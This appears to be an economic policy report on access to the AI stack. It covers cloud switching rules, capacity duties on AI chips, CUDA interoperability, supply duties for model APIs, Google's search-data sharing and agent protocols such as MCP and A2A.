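The licensing problem is a form of margin squeeze. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers on Azure, its own cloud. If Azure customers pay $10 for the software and $20 for the server, and AWS pays $16 for the same software, AWS has to supply the server for $14 to match the total price.

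AI gives customers another reason to stay with their cloud provider. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The Commission added that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand AI creates.

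### The EU's switching rules

The European Union wrote its Data Act after few cloud providers took up voluntary codes on switching. The rules have applied since September 2025. A customer gives at most two months' notice, and the provider then has 30 days to help complete the move while keeping the service running. A provider that finds this technically unfeasible must justify this within 14 working days, and can take up to seven months. The customer may extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs. Afterwards it has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

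The technical duties depend on what the customer rents.

| Type of service | Example | The provider's main technical duty |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers, storage, AI chips | Take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" on the new cloud |
| Platform | A managed database or a tool for building software | Offer open interfaces free of charge and export data in a common machine-readable format |
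| Software | Email or an office suite | The same as for platforms |
| Custom-built | A system made for one customer | Fewer duties |

Functional equivalence means that, after the move, the new service gives a materially comparable result for the same input. It covers only features that both clouds offer. The old provider has to supply information, documentation and technical support, but need not rebuild its service in a rival's data centre, whose workings it cannot see. A firm that moves from one cloud's Nvidia chips to another's should achieve functional equivalence easily. A firm that moves from Google's TPUs to Nvidia chips will get less help, because the two share fewer features.

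The Act's strictest duty covers rented servers, which are the easiest product to switch because a program that runs on one will run on most others. Customers depend most on databases and other platform services, for which the Act requires only interfaces and exported data.

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including egress fees. Until then, they may recover only their costs. Providers may still charge customers who use two clouds side by side for the cost of transfers, as Microsoft does, although Google has dropped the fee, according to TechRound. They may also charge ordinary service fees until the contract ends, and proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Such a penalty could easily exceed the egress fee that the Act abolishes.

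These duties apply only to the provider the customer is leaving, so other cloud providers need not have chips available. During a shortage, the thirty-person firm might have the right to switch but be unable to find another provider with enough chips available.

The EU is already revising the Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* analyses a compromise text from the member states that would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The exemptions would cover services largely adapted to one customer and the non-infrastructure services of small and some mid-sized providers. Infrastructure providers would get no exemption, and the January 2027 ban would stay. The text would confirm that providers may charge early-termination penalties, and it would have BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, help coordinate enforcement.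 It would leave open whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only move its data elsewhere while the contract runs.

A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) warned that broad exemptions would weaken customers' rights and fragment the rules. Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text.

### The British and EU cases

The British case began in October 2023, when the communications regulator Ofcom referred the cloud market to the CMA. In July 2025 the CMA's investigation recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation, which would let the CMA impose binding rules. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments, which Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* described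 as non-binding.

Both companies promised British customers who switch providers free data transfer for at least 180 days, even if they move only one service. They also promised cheaper transfers for customers who use several clouds, direct links between their data centres and those of rivals, and a process through which competitors can request technical information. Both are writing the promises on fees into customers' contracts, so customers can enforce them even though the CMA cannot.

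*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October the two companies had begun linking their data centres to rivals' and had dropped their switching fees. The CMA now wants it to be easier for customers to manage logins and access across clouds. It will review progress again in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, so it opened a separate case on the company's business software. In October 2026 it proposed strategic market status for that business, and it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026).

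On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers under the DMA, according to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The companies have until June 2027 to comply. Neither cloud meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users and suit consumer services better than business services. The Commission relied on other evidence, including nearly two decades of market leadership and proprietary features that make it hard for customers to leave.

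The designation's effects are less clear. Lawmakers wrote the DMA with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind, and its duty to give businesses access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms covers only those three. A third Commission investigation, opened in November 2025 to find out whether the DMA's obligations work for the cloud, is still running, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

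### Why a chip is unlike a telephone line

A telephone incumbent could rent out a household's copper loop without turning anyone away. But when a customer leaves Google's assistant for the thirty-person firm's, Google can use the chips that served that customer to serve someone else. Renting those chips to the firm would leave another customer without them.

Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Each costs $2.00 an hour over its working life, including a normal return on the investment. Chips are scarce, so they rent for $3.50 an hour. A regulator orders the company to reserve 200 of them for entrants at cost. Entrants would take 250 at that price, and the open-market price has to rise by 25 cents, to $3.75, before other customers give up 100.

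| | Before the duty | After the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators rented by entrants | 100 | 200 |
| Price entrants pay per hour | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| Accelerators that entrants want and cannot get | 0 | 50 |
| Accelerators left for other customers | 900 | 800 |
| Price other customers pay per hour | $3.50 | $3.75 |
| Company's income per hour | $3,500 | $3,400 |

The duty moves 100 accelerators from other customers to entrants without adding any computing power, and half of the cheap hours go to entrants who were already paying full price. Because the reserved hours cost less than the market price, a queue forms and the regulator has to decide who comes first. An entrant could also resell an hour for $3.75 and make $1.75 without building anything, much as some telephone companies once relied on fees for internet calls. To stop that, the regulator would have to monitor how each entrant uses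 its chips.

The duty's effect on building depends on how much capacity the company must reserve. This example assumes that a new accelerator still costs $2.00 an hour, that a shortage price of $3.50 and a glut price of $1.00 are equally likely, and, for simplicity, that the duty does not change the open-market price.

| Share reserved for entrants at cost | Income per hour in a shortage | Income per hour in a glut | Average |
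|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.50 | $1.00 | $2.25 |
| 20 percent | $3.20 | $1.00 | $2.10 |
| 40 percent | $2.90 | $1.00 | $1.95 |

Entrants rely on the duty only in a shortage, since in a glut they can rent more cheaply on the open market. The company still builds if it must reserve 20 percent, but not if it must reserve 40 percent, because it then expects to lose money. In this example it breaks even at one third. In practice, the higher open-market price would give the company back some of its income, so the true break-even point would be higher, and a regulator would struggle to estimate it.

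A badly designed capacity duty would do more damage than the mistakes in copper regulation did. American regulators set rents for copper wires that were mostly already in the ground, while a capacity duty would mainly affect chips that nobody has bought yet. If AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson estimated, companies installed about 70 percent of it within the past year.

The regulator could instead set the rent at the market price of $3.50, which would leave the incentive to build unchanged. The FCC feared that a similar rule for telephone loops would protect monopoly profits, but in a real shortage a chip's high price also reflects what other customers would pay for it. The entrant, however, would gain only a guaranteed place in the queue, which helps if the owner has been refusing to serve it but not if the entrant cannot afford the price.

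### The case for a capacity duty, and the alternatives

The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all sell AI products that compete with their customers'. During a shortage they lose little by turning a rival away, so entrants' access is least secure when they need it most. Suppose a rival would use an accelerator hour to take business worth 50 cents of profit to the cloud company's own assistant. In a shortage, the company can sell the hour to a drug company for the same $3.50 the rival would pay and keep the 50 cents. In a glut, it might have no other buyer, so turning the rival away would mean giving up $1.00 of rent to protect 50 cents of profit.

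Entrants also need more computing power as they grow. Running AI agents costs substantially more than training the models, and the cost rises with use, according to *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. An entrant with a popular product may have to double its computing power within months. Marciniak notes that large companies can reserve scarce capacity years in advance, which a thirty-person firm cannot do.

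The evidence that cloud companies shut out rivals is limited. Google and Amazon both supply computing power to Anthropic, whose models compete with their own. But both have also invested in Anthropic, and it buys more computing power than any small entrant could, so its experience may not be typical.

A non-discrimination rule, a milder remedy, would let the owner charge what it likes but require it to offer rivals the same prices, chips and waiting times as comparable customers. Comparing rivals with the owner's own AI division is harder. If Google's cloud business charged its Gemini team $10 an hour, the money would stay inside Google and Gemini would be no worse off. An equal price would therefore not guarantee equal access. The regulator would need to see how the owner divides its chips, or require its AI division to book them through the same system as outsiders, as BT's retail business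 had to when ordering from Openreach. The Autorité wants a non-discrimination rule for the marketplaces where clouds sell access to AI models.

Governments can also buy or build computing power and offer it to researchers and small firms. Marciniak supports public capacity for universities, so that they can test developers' claims without relying on the companies they are evaluating. If chip makers have sold out, a government's order also displaces someone else's. But the government pays the market price, which encourages manufacturers to expand, and taxpayers can see the cost, whereas the cost of a capacity duty is hidden in other customers' bills. Public capacity is unlikely to be large enough to run a popular commercial assistant, and the British government has said the country cannot "own the AI stack", particularly its most expensive layers.

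### CUDA and open interfaces to chips

CUDA is the software platform that Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips. Most AI developers never write in it directly but use a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building models, which calls Nvidia's libraries of routines. Nvidia tunes those routines to each generation of its chips. A rival chip maker has to supply a substitute for every routine. AMD has its own platform, ROCm, and Google has a compiler that turns framework code into instructions for its TPUs.

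A simple PyTorch program may run on a rival chip with few changes. Moving is harder for a developer that has written its own CUDA routines or tuned thousands of chips to work together. A program can also run correctly on a rival chip but more slowly. If it reaches 70 percent of its speed on an Nvidia chip, the rival chip has to rent for 30 percent less to match Nvidia's cost per answer.

An open-interface rule would avoid the main problem with a capacity duty, because a developer that runs CUDA programs on AMD's chips takes no chip away from Nvidia. The rule could require Nvidia to publish full documentation, as the Commission required of Microsoft in 2004, and to drop licence terms that hinder rivals, such as the one that has barred users from decompiling CUDA's output to run it on other makers' chips. American law already gives rivals some room to copy interfaces. In *Google v. Oracle*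 (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use.

Mandating access to CUDA's interface would probably bring modest benefits, because the interface specifies what each routine must do, while much of CUDA's value lies in how fast Nvidia's versions do it. A duty to make those routines run well on AMD's chips would require Nvidia's engineers to help a competitor, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they were making a real effort.

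The largest buyers are also reducing their dependence on Nvidia by using Google's TPUs and AMD's chips. The CMA expects AI coding agents to make moving between clouds at least somewhat easier, and they should help with moving between chips too. Small developers have fewer engineers to spare for switching, but many buy access to a finished model and never program a chip.

### How each mandate fares on the first four questions

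| | Switching rule | Capacity duty | Open chip interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a lasting bottleneck? | Yes, for customers already settled on a cloud | Only while chips are scarce | Yes for small developers, weakening for large ones |
| Can outsiders check access? | Fees, deadlines and export formats, yes | With difficulty | Documentation, yes; speed, hardly |
| Is there a price that keeps investment going? | Yes; zero or cost for a small part of the bill | At cost, a large share deters building; at market price, it does not | No access price needed |
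| How could the incumbent evade it? | Discounts, penalties, software prices | Worse chips, or keeping chips for itself | Late documentation, restrictive licences |

The leading cloud providers have held their positions long enough to justify slow procedures, but the chip shortage may not last as long. The British case took about two and a half years to go from Ofcom's referral to voluntary commitments. At Emberson's rate, the world's AI computing capacity would grow nearly twentyfold in that time, so a capacity duty drafted now could take effect after the shortage has turned into a glut.

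A regulator can check whether a customer's data was moved out within 30 days and what the transfer cost, but an "accelerator hour" is much harder to define. A new chip does far more work than a three-year-old one, and training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place with fast links between them. A chip owner could meet a quota of hours with old, scattered chips that it may reclaim at an hour's notice. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify the chips' generation, location and connections and the length of each reservation, and revise all of these as each new chip arrives.

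If the duty covered only capacity that companies offer for rent, Amazon or Google could also avoid it by keeping more chips for their own models, leaving entrants with a share of a smaller pool. Extending the duty to every chip a company owns would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to judge how much computing power Google needs for its own search engine.

Evasion of a switching rule is easier to detect, because the evidence is mostly in contracts. A provider that can no longer charge for data transfers can offer a larger discount for a three-year commitment and charge a penalty for leaving early, and the Data Act allows both within limits. It can also add proprietary features, which its customers may want. Some smaller providers told the CMA that public contracts were not fairly put out to tender and that the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior officials,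 as Tech Policy Press reported. No switching rule addresses these complaints.

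## AI models: weights, APIs and supply to rivals

A firm that buys access to a finished model depends on the model's developer. Lawmakers could reduce that dependence in four ways. A common-format rule would make developers accept requests in the same format, so that customers could change models without rewriting their software. A supply duty would make developers sell access to everyone, including competitors, on equal terms. A disclosure rule would make them publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough chips could run it. A data-sharing rule would give rivals the data that models and AI search services need. The EU has ordered Google to share search data. The other three are only proposals or things some developers already do by choice.

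### How a model API works

An app that uses a model API sends a request to the developer's servers. The request specifies the model and includes a key that identifies the customer, the prompt (the customer's standing instructions), the conversation so far and a description of any tools the model may use, such as a flight search. The model returns an answer or a call to one of the tools. If it calls a tool, the app runs it, sends back the results and waits for the next reply.

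Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In June 2026, prices for the main models ranged from a few cents to tens of dollars per million tokens, according to France's Autorité de la concurrence. Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

Google, DeepSeek and many other developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, though no law requires it, and free software translates between that format and others. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) suggested a common API so that an app built on OpenAI's model could switch to Google's more easily. The market has since supplied much of this, so a legal standard would add little. It could also slow down new features if developers first had to agree on how to describe each one.

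Cloud companies also run marketplaces that sell many developers' models through one account. Amazon's offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. The Autorité de la concurrence listed where the main models were on sale on 1 June 2026.

| Model | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI's Grok 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
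| Google's Gemini 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon's Nova | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (published weights) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five months earlier, *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) had described GPT-5 as tied to Microsoft's cloud and Claude as missing from it. Both arrangements ended without a mandate. Google and Amazon still sell their own closed models only through their own clouds. The Autorité de la concurrence wants a non-discrimination rule for these marketplaces and suggests the DMA as a way to impose it.

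### What switching models costs

The thirty-person firm could send its requests to a different model within a day, but getting equally good results would take longer. Suppose it spends $30,000 a month on one model and another developer offers similar quality for 20 percent less.

The firm developed its prompts over a year by correcting one model's mistakes. The new model does not need some of those instructions and follows others too literally. It also chooses different tools, or enters dates in a format the booking system rejects. On the firm's 2,000 test tasks, the success rate falls from 94 to 86 percent. Two engineers then spend four weeks rewriting prompts and tool descriptions, and the firm runs the whole test ten times at 50 cents a task.

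| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Changing the request format | $800 |
| Rewriting prompts and tool descriptions | $32,000 |
| Testing | $10,000 |
| Total | $42,800 |

A common format would save the firm the first $800. Savings of $6,000 a month from the cheaper model take about seven months to cover the rest, and by then a third model may be better value.

A firm that switches model developers may lose any model it paid the old developer to fine-tune (train further on the firm's own examples), because the adjusted weights usually stay on the developer's servers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) includes the re-engineering and re-testing needed to switch in its test for when a model API is a bottleneck. The test also covers whether the developer competes with its customers and whether it could degrade their service without raising the price. Firms can protect themselves by using several models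 from the start, as the French water and waste company Veolia does.

### The common-carrier argument

A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, has to serve everyone on the same terms. Narechania and Sitaraman would extend that duty to AI models and other layers of the AI stack. Goldstein and Salib dispute most steps of the argument for doing so in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026).

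Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the developer with the most customers can spread its training costs over more of them. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that many fields will support only one or a few models. Goldstein and Salib reply that the relevant measure is training cost relative to market size. They cite an estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 and put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion, so the market is large enough for several developers. Later developers can also catch up for less money. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million. Neither figure includes research costs.

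A popular model collects more conversations, improves by learning from them, and so attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, having them attempt tasks in virtual environments where software can check the results. This depends more on good engineers than on a large audience. Narechania and Sitaraman had argued that reinforcement learning favours popular models, since a model can also learn from its users' reactions. Companies that answered the Autorité de la concurrence's consultation still thought feedback from many users was crucial. That advantage probably belongs to the owner of a popular app, which may not be the company that trained the model.

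The best-supported step in Narechania and Sitaraman's argument is that developers sell apps in competition with their own customers, which gives them a reason to treat those customers badly. Developers also take stakes in their customers. Ramzanali and Rajan note that OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal-software company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups.

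Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that customers can simply use open models, which would make a supply duty on model developers much less important. Some licences carry restrictions. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires Meta's approval for products with more than 700 million users. Anyone who runs an open model at scale also needs the big companies' chips and cloud services. And a large company can use open software to strengthen its own position, as Google did with Android. The licence limit hardly affects a small entrant. The dependence on cloud companies is real, but a supply duty on model developers would not remove it.

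One argument for setting rules in advance is that antitrust cases come too late. MCI's suit against AT&T, which took eleven years, supports this. Goldstein and Salib fear that utility-style rules on price and quality would reduce the reward for building a better model, in a market where prices are already falling. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 earlier in 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August.

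Ramzanali and Rajan propose a narrower rule that avoids much of this dispute. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leading developer can exploit its customers for a few months before the next one overtakes it. Under their rule, a developer that offers an API could not unreasonably discriminate in access, price, speed or quality, either among similar customers or in favour of its own apps. It could still set its own prices, sell different tiers of service, and refuse criminals, fraudsters and the AI projects of hostile states. They would prefer Congress to enact the rule. The case for it holds even if models are not a natural monopoly, as long as customers cannot replace a model quickly and developers compete with those customers.

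### Developers that cut off rivals

Windsurf sold an AI coding tool, and many of its users relied on Anthropic's Claude. In April 2025 its annualised revenue was $100 million, and OpenAI opened talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month after the press reported a deal on 5 May, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users moved to competing tools. OpenAI never completed the purchase, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and the start-up Cognition bought the remaining business.

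Anthropic's Claude Code also competed with Windsurf, so Anthropic had two possible motives. The evidence points mainly to concern about OpenAI. By the end of 2025, Windsurf had a new owner and offered more than 20 models, including Claude, even though it still competed with Claude Code.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. In January 2026 it restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic, so Anthropic in effect chose whom Cursor could serve with Claude.

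Governments can interrupt supply too. On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to limit foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and lifted the limits a few weeks later. A supply duty would not have helped those customers, because the law required Anthropic to limit their access.

Anthropic's refusals were aimed at companies that train competing models, or at one that such a company was about to buy, so they are weak evidence that developers shut out small app makers in general. But every major developer reserves the right to disconnect competing apps, and American antitrust law is unlikely to stop them, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. Start-ups and their investors have to plan for being cut off. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the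 winners* argues for an outright ban on cutting off customers for competing with the developer.

A notice rule would be a milder remedy. Changing models takes weeks, and Windsurf had five days. A rule requiring three months' notice and a written reason would have given Windsurf time to move its customers in an orderly way, without forcing Anthropic to supply OpenAI indefinitely.

### Contract terms against building rival models

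Model developers often contractually forbid customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models. The Autorité de la concurrence cites OpenAI's terms as an example and counts such clauses among the ways an API limits its customers' freedom to innovate.

Developers want these clauses because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival that buys 500,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, pays $10,000. The developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars building the model that wrote them. The copy will usually be weaker, but it may be good enough to take customers. American telephone incumbents complained that rivals could rent their successful investments without sharing the risk of failure. Distillation strengthens that complaint, because the rival keeps its trained model after it stops paying.

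In *LLMs should be common carriers*, the blogger vrypan (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that developers should charge whatever the market will bear but let paying customers use the answers for any lawful purpose, including distillation. The post compares the ban to a telephone company forbidding customers to build competing services over its lines. The comparison works for a ban on competing apps but less well for a ban on distillation, because using Bell's network did not teach callers how to build one.

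A supply duty could protect customers who build apps and leave the ban on distillation in place. The hard cases would be firms that use a large model's answers to train a small one for a single job, such as sorting customer emails. The drafters would have to say whether that counts as competing with the developer. Otherwise, the developer would decide.

### Resellers and their biggest cost

In the industry, a "wrapper" is a product that adds an interface and some tools to another company's model. Like the American entrants that rented an incumbent's entire telephone line under UNE-P, a wrapper company can enter quickly with little investment but depends on a competitor for nearly everything. It can choose among several model developers but has no legal right to supply from any of them, whereas a telephone entrant had one possible supplier in each town and a legal right to rent its lines at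 a price based on cost.

Model developers' own apps can squeeze the margins of outside firms that build on their models. Many of these apps charge a flat monthly subscription, while outside firms pay by the token. The next table shows a heavy user who pays $100 a month for a coding assistant and gives it 100 tasks. The API price of $1.20 a task matches one consultancy's estimate, cited by the Autorité de la concurrence, of the average cost of a complex agent task in 2026. The other figures are invented.

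| Per month | Developer's own app | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription price | $100 | $100 |
| Running the model | $40 (actual cost) | $120 (API price) |
| Software, support and marketing | $15 | $15 |
| Profit or loss | $45 profit | $35 loss |

This looks like the margin squeeze that European authorities punished in telecoms, but a light user with 20 tasks a month costs the wrapper only $24 in API fees, for a profit of $61. If half its customers are heavy users and half are light, it makes an average of $13 per customer. A regulator would need to know how much the developer's own subscribers use to judge whether an equally efficient rival could survive.

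The Autorité de la concurrence treats exclusion through pricing as a possible risk, not an established practice. Agents may also be making flat prices too expensive for model developers to offer, because they can use up to a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary task. Anthropic began charging business customers by use in April 2026. Unlike UNE-P entrants, a wrapper company can defend itself by sending easy tasks to a cheap open model and paying for the expensive one only when necessary.

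### Is there a lasting bottleneck?

No developer has stayed ahead for long. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI received half of companies' spending on model APIs at the end of 2023. By 2025, Ramzanali and Rajan report, Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 percent and Google's at 21 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic were entrants that overtook Google, which had invented the design behind today's language models. Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones.

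The set of leading companies is more stable than their ranking. The same three companies had more than 84 percent of the worldwide market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The Autorité also doubts that open models will always be good enough for a firm to stay competitive.

A model six months behind the best is good enough for drafting emails or answering customers' questions, so there is no bottleneck for ordinary work. A firm that needs the best model for the hardest tasks has two or three suppliers at any time. Goldstein and Salib themselves say developers can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that the best closed model can do and no open model can. Those tasks may be few, but they could include much of the work that customers pay most for.

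The gap matters more if developers sell their best models only to selected customers, which the OECD calls selective access. A law firm that can't buy the model its rival uses gains little from several cheap models that match last year's best. A neutrality rule limited to developers that already offer an API might not help the firm either, because the developer might not offer that model through its API.

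### Publishing the weights

A developer cannot cut off a company that holds the model's weights, and the company does not pay the developer's API price. But it needs chips to run the model, and eight of them at $3.50 an hour each cost about $20,000 a month, however few customers use the service. A firm with a $5,000 monthly API bill would do better to buy from one of the companies that host open models and compete on price.

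Developers already publish the weights of many models, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen, some of Mistral's and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Compulsory disclosure would therefore mainly add the newest closed models, whose developers spend money to gain a lead of a few months. European telecoms incumbents built less fibre when they expected to have to rent it out at a regulated price. Under compulsory disclosure, AI developers would receive nothing for their weights and could never take them back.

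### Google's search data

An AI assistant that answers questions about today's news or local restaurants has to look things up. Its developer can buy results from a search engine, but a company with its own search engine can choose sources better. The Autorité de la concurrence found this advantage strongest for general-purpose and news assistants, while assistants for businesses may be able to rely on the customer's internal data.

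Search engines improve by recording what people type and which results they click. Suppose people ask Google a particular medical question 90 times a month, and a rival handles one search for every 90 of Google's. The rival gets the question about once a month and learns almost nothing about which page answered it.

The DMA requires Google to share search data with other search engines. On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision on how, because Google's existing offer had not worked. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision settles four points:

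- **Eligibility:** AI chatbots that offer search can receive the data, as well as ordinary search engines.
- **Scope and privacy:** Google must share the same data it collects to improve its own search, after anonymising it by a method with several layers.
- **Vetting:** Google may check beforehand whether a particular recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data-protection risks.
- **Price:** Google must use a set formula and a transparent process.

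Google has to start sharing data in January 2027. The order carries no fine because this type of proceeding only spells out what a gatekeeper must do. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google appealed in September, arguing that the order lacks adequate safeguards and that users don't know about the sharing and haven't agreed to it.

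The privacy concern is serious because nobody can recall data after sharing it. Protecting privacy also limits what the order can achieve. Rivals already see plenty of common searches, which reveal little about anyone. They lack the unusual searches, which are the most likely to identify a person, so careful anonymisation will remove many of them. The Commission can later change the method in light of independent evaluations.

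*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that AI developers need less data than people assume and that sharing rules imposed in advance would harm innovation. The first point is persuasive for training, where better engineering can replace some data. But a new search engine cannot use better engineering to find out which results people clicked on Google. Google would also still have its data after sharing it, whereas a duty to rent out scarce chips would leave their owner with fewer to use.

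### Can a regulator enforce these duties?

| | Common format | Supply on equal terms | Published weights | Search data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a lasting bottleneck? | No | Only at the frontier, where the leader changes | Only at the frontier, where the leader changes | Yes |
| Can outsiders check access? | Yes | Yes for API customers; hardly for the developer's own app | Yes | Partly |
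| Is there a price that keeps investment going? | No price needed | Yes, if developers set it | No | Probably; sharing costs little |
| How could the incumbent evade it? | Keep new features outside the format | Delay, usage limits, safety refusals | Publish late, or publish a weaker version | Remove too much data, vet slowly |

Model access is easier to inspect than telephone orders were. A regulator can send identical requests through two customers' accounts and compare price, speed and results. If the model completes 90 percent of tasks for one customer and 87 percent for the other, 1,000 tasks on each account are just enough to show that the gap is probably not due to chance. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 7,500 tasks on each account, which would cost $3,750 per account at 50 cents a task.

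The developer's own app is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see which version of the model it uses or what priority it gets. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that equal-treatment rules are harder to police than a ban on owning both businesses. Britain's solution for BT would also work here, by requiring the developer's app to use the same API as everyone else's.

Setting the price would be the regulator's hardest task. If a model costs $1 billion to train and sells 500 trillion tokens before a better one replaces it, each million tokens must contribute $2 towards training. If it sells half as many, each million must contribute $4. The regulator would have to guess sales in advance, and the model might be obsolete before the proceeding ended. Ramzanali and Rajan avoid the problem by letting the developer set the price. But, as with chips, an equal price means little when the developer's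 own app pays it to the same company.

Delay would be the easiest way to evade a supply duty. A developer could launch each new model in its own app and add it to the API three months later for all outside customers. They would be treated equally, but they would miss much of the period in which the model was the best available. A developer could also say that it had run out of capacity, which in a chip shortage would often be true. Ramzanali and Rajan report a Federal Trade Commission finding that one cloud company gave a large model developer it had partnered with priority over a start-up for its best chips. An effective rule would need to set the same release date for the API and the developer's own app, and require a record of who waited for capacity and for how long.

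## Agent protocols and the right to send an agent to online services

The thirty-person firm can rent chips and buy access to a model, but its assistant can't book a table or pay a bill without access to services that other companies run. That access takes a technical connection and the service owner's permission. Agent protocols have made the connection much easier to build. Permission is still up to the owner, though a bill in the US Senate would require the largest platforms to grant it.

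### How MCP and A2A connect an agent to a service

Suppose a user asks the firm's assistant to move a dentist's appointment, and the user's calendar provider supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

1. The calendar company runs an MCP server. The assistant contains a matching program, called a client, which contacts the server and settles which version of the protocol they will use.
2. The user signs in on the calendar company's own page and approves a limited permission, such as reading and moving events. The company gives the assistant a digital token that stands for this permission, so the assistant never needs the password.
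3. The client asks what the server can do. The server returns a list of functions, each with a description in ordinary language and the information it needs. To move an event, for example, it needs the event's identifier and the new time.
4. The assistant passes this list to its model together with the user's request. The model chooses a function and fills in the details.
5. The client sends the call. The server checks the token, changes the calendar and returns the result, which the model reads before it answers the user.

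Ten assistants that each connect to 200 services need 2,000 separate connectors if there is no shared format. A shared format reduces this to 210 programs, with one client for each assistant and one server for each service.

An MCP function does one defined job, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another, such as asking an airline's agent to rebook a cancelled trip. The airline publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how callers prove their identity. The user's assistant reads the card and sends the request, and the airline's agent opens a task. The task may stay open for hours, and the airline's agent can ask a question, such as whether the traveller would accept a stop in Denver. The airline does not have to reveal which model or tools its agent uses.

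The owner of the service can refuse access at every stage. Neither protocol requires the calendar company to run a server, issue a token or keep honouring a token it has issued. A company can also adopt MCP in full and accept connections only from its business partners.

### Who controls the protocols

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation six months earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's paying members decide how to spend its money, while the engineers who maintain MCP decide on changes to the format.

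In its July 2026 opinion on AI agents (26-A-05), France's Autorité de la concurrence saw a risk that a few companies would control the standards for agents. Three developers already had most of the agent market. A company can steer a standard without owning it by employing most of the engineers who maintain it, launching new functions in its own assistant months before they reach the common specification, or running the directory in which agents look for servers. Neutral ownership does protect entrants against a sudden licence fee, the simplest way to close the standard.

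The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The initiative supports the industry's work on open protocols and studies how an agent can prove its identity and show on whose behalf it is acting. Companies follow NIST's standards voluntarily. A good identity standard would remove one legitimate reason to refuse an agent, but service owners could still refuse.

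### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's cloud business was a founding member of the Agentic AI Foundation, but Amazon's online store keeps other companies' agents out. The company's dispute with Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine, has become the main American test of whether Amazon may do so.

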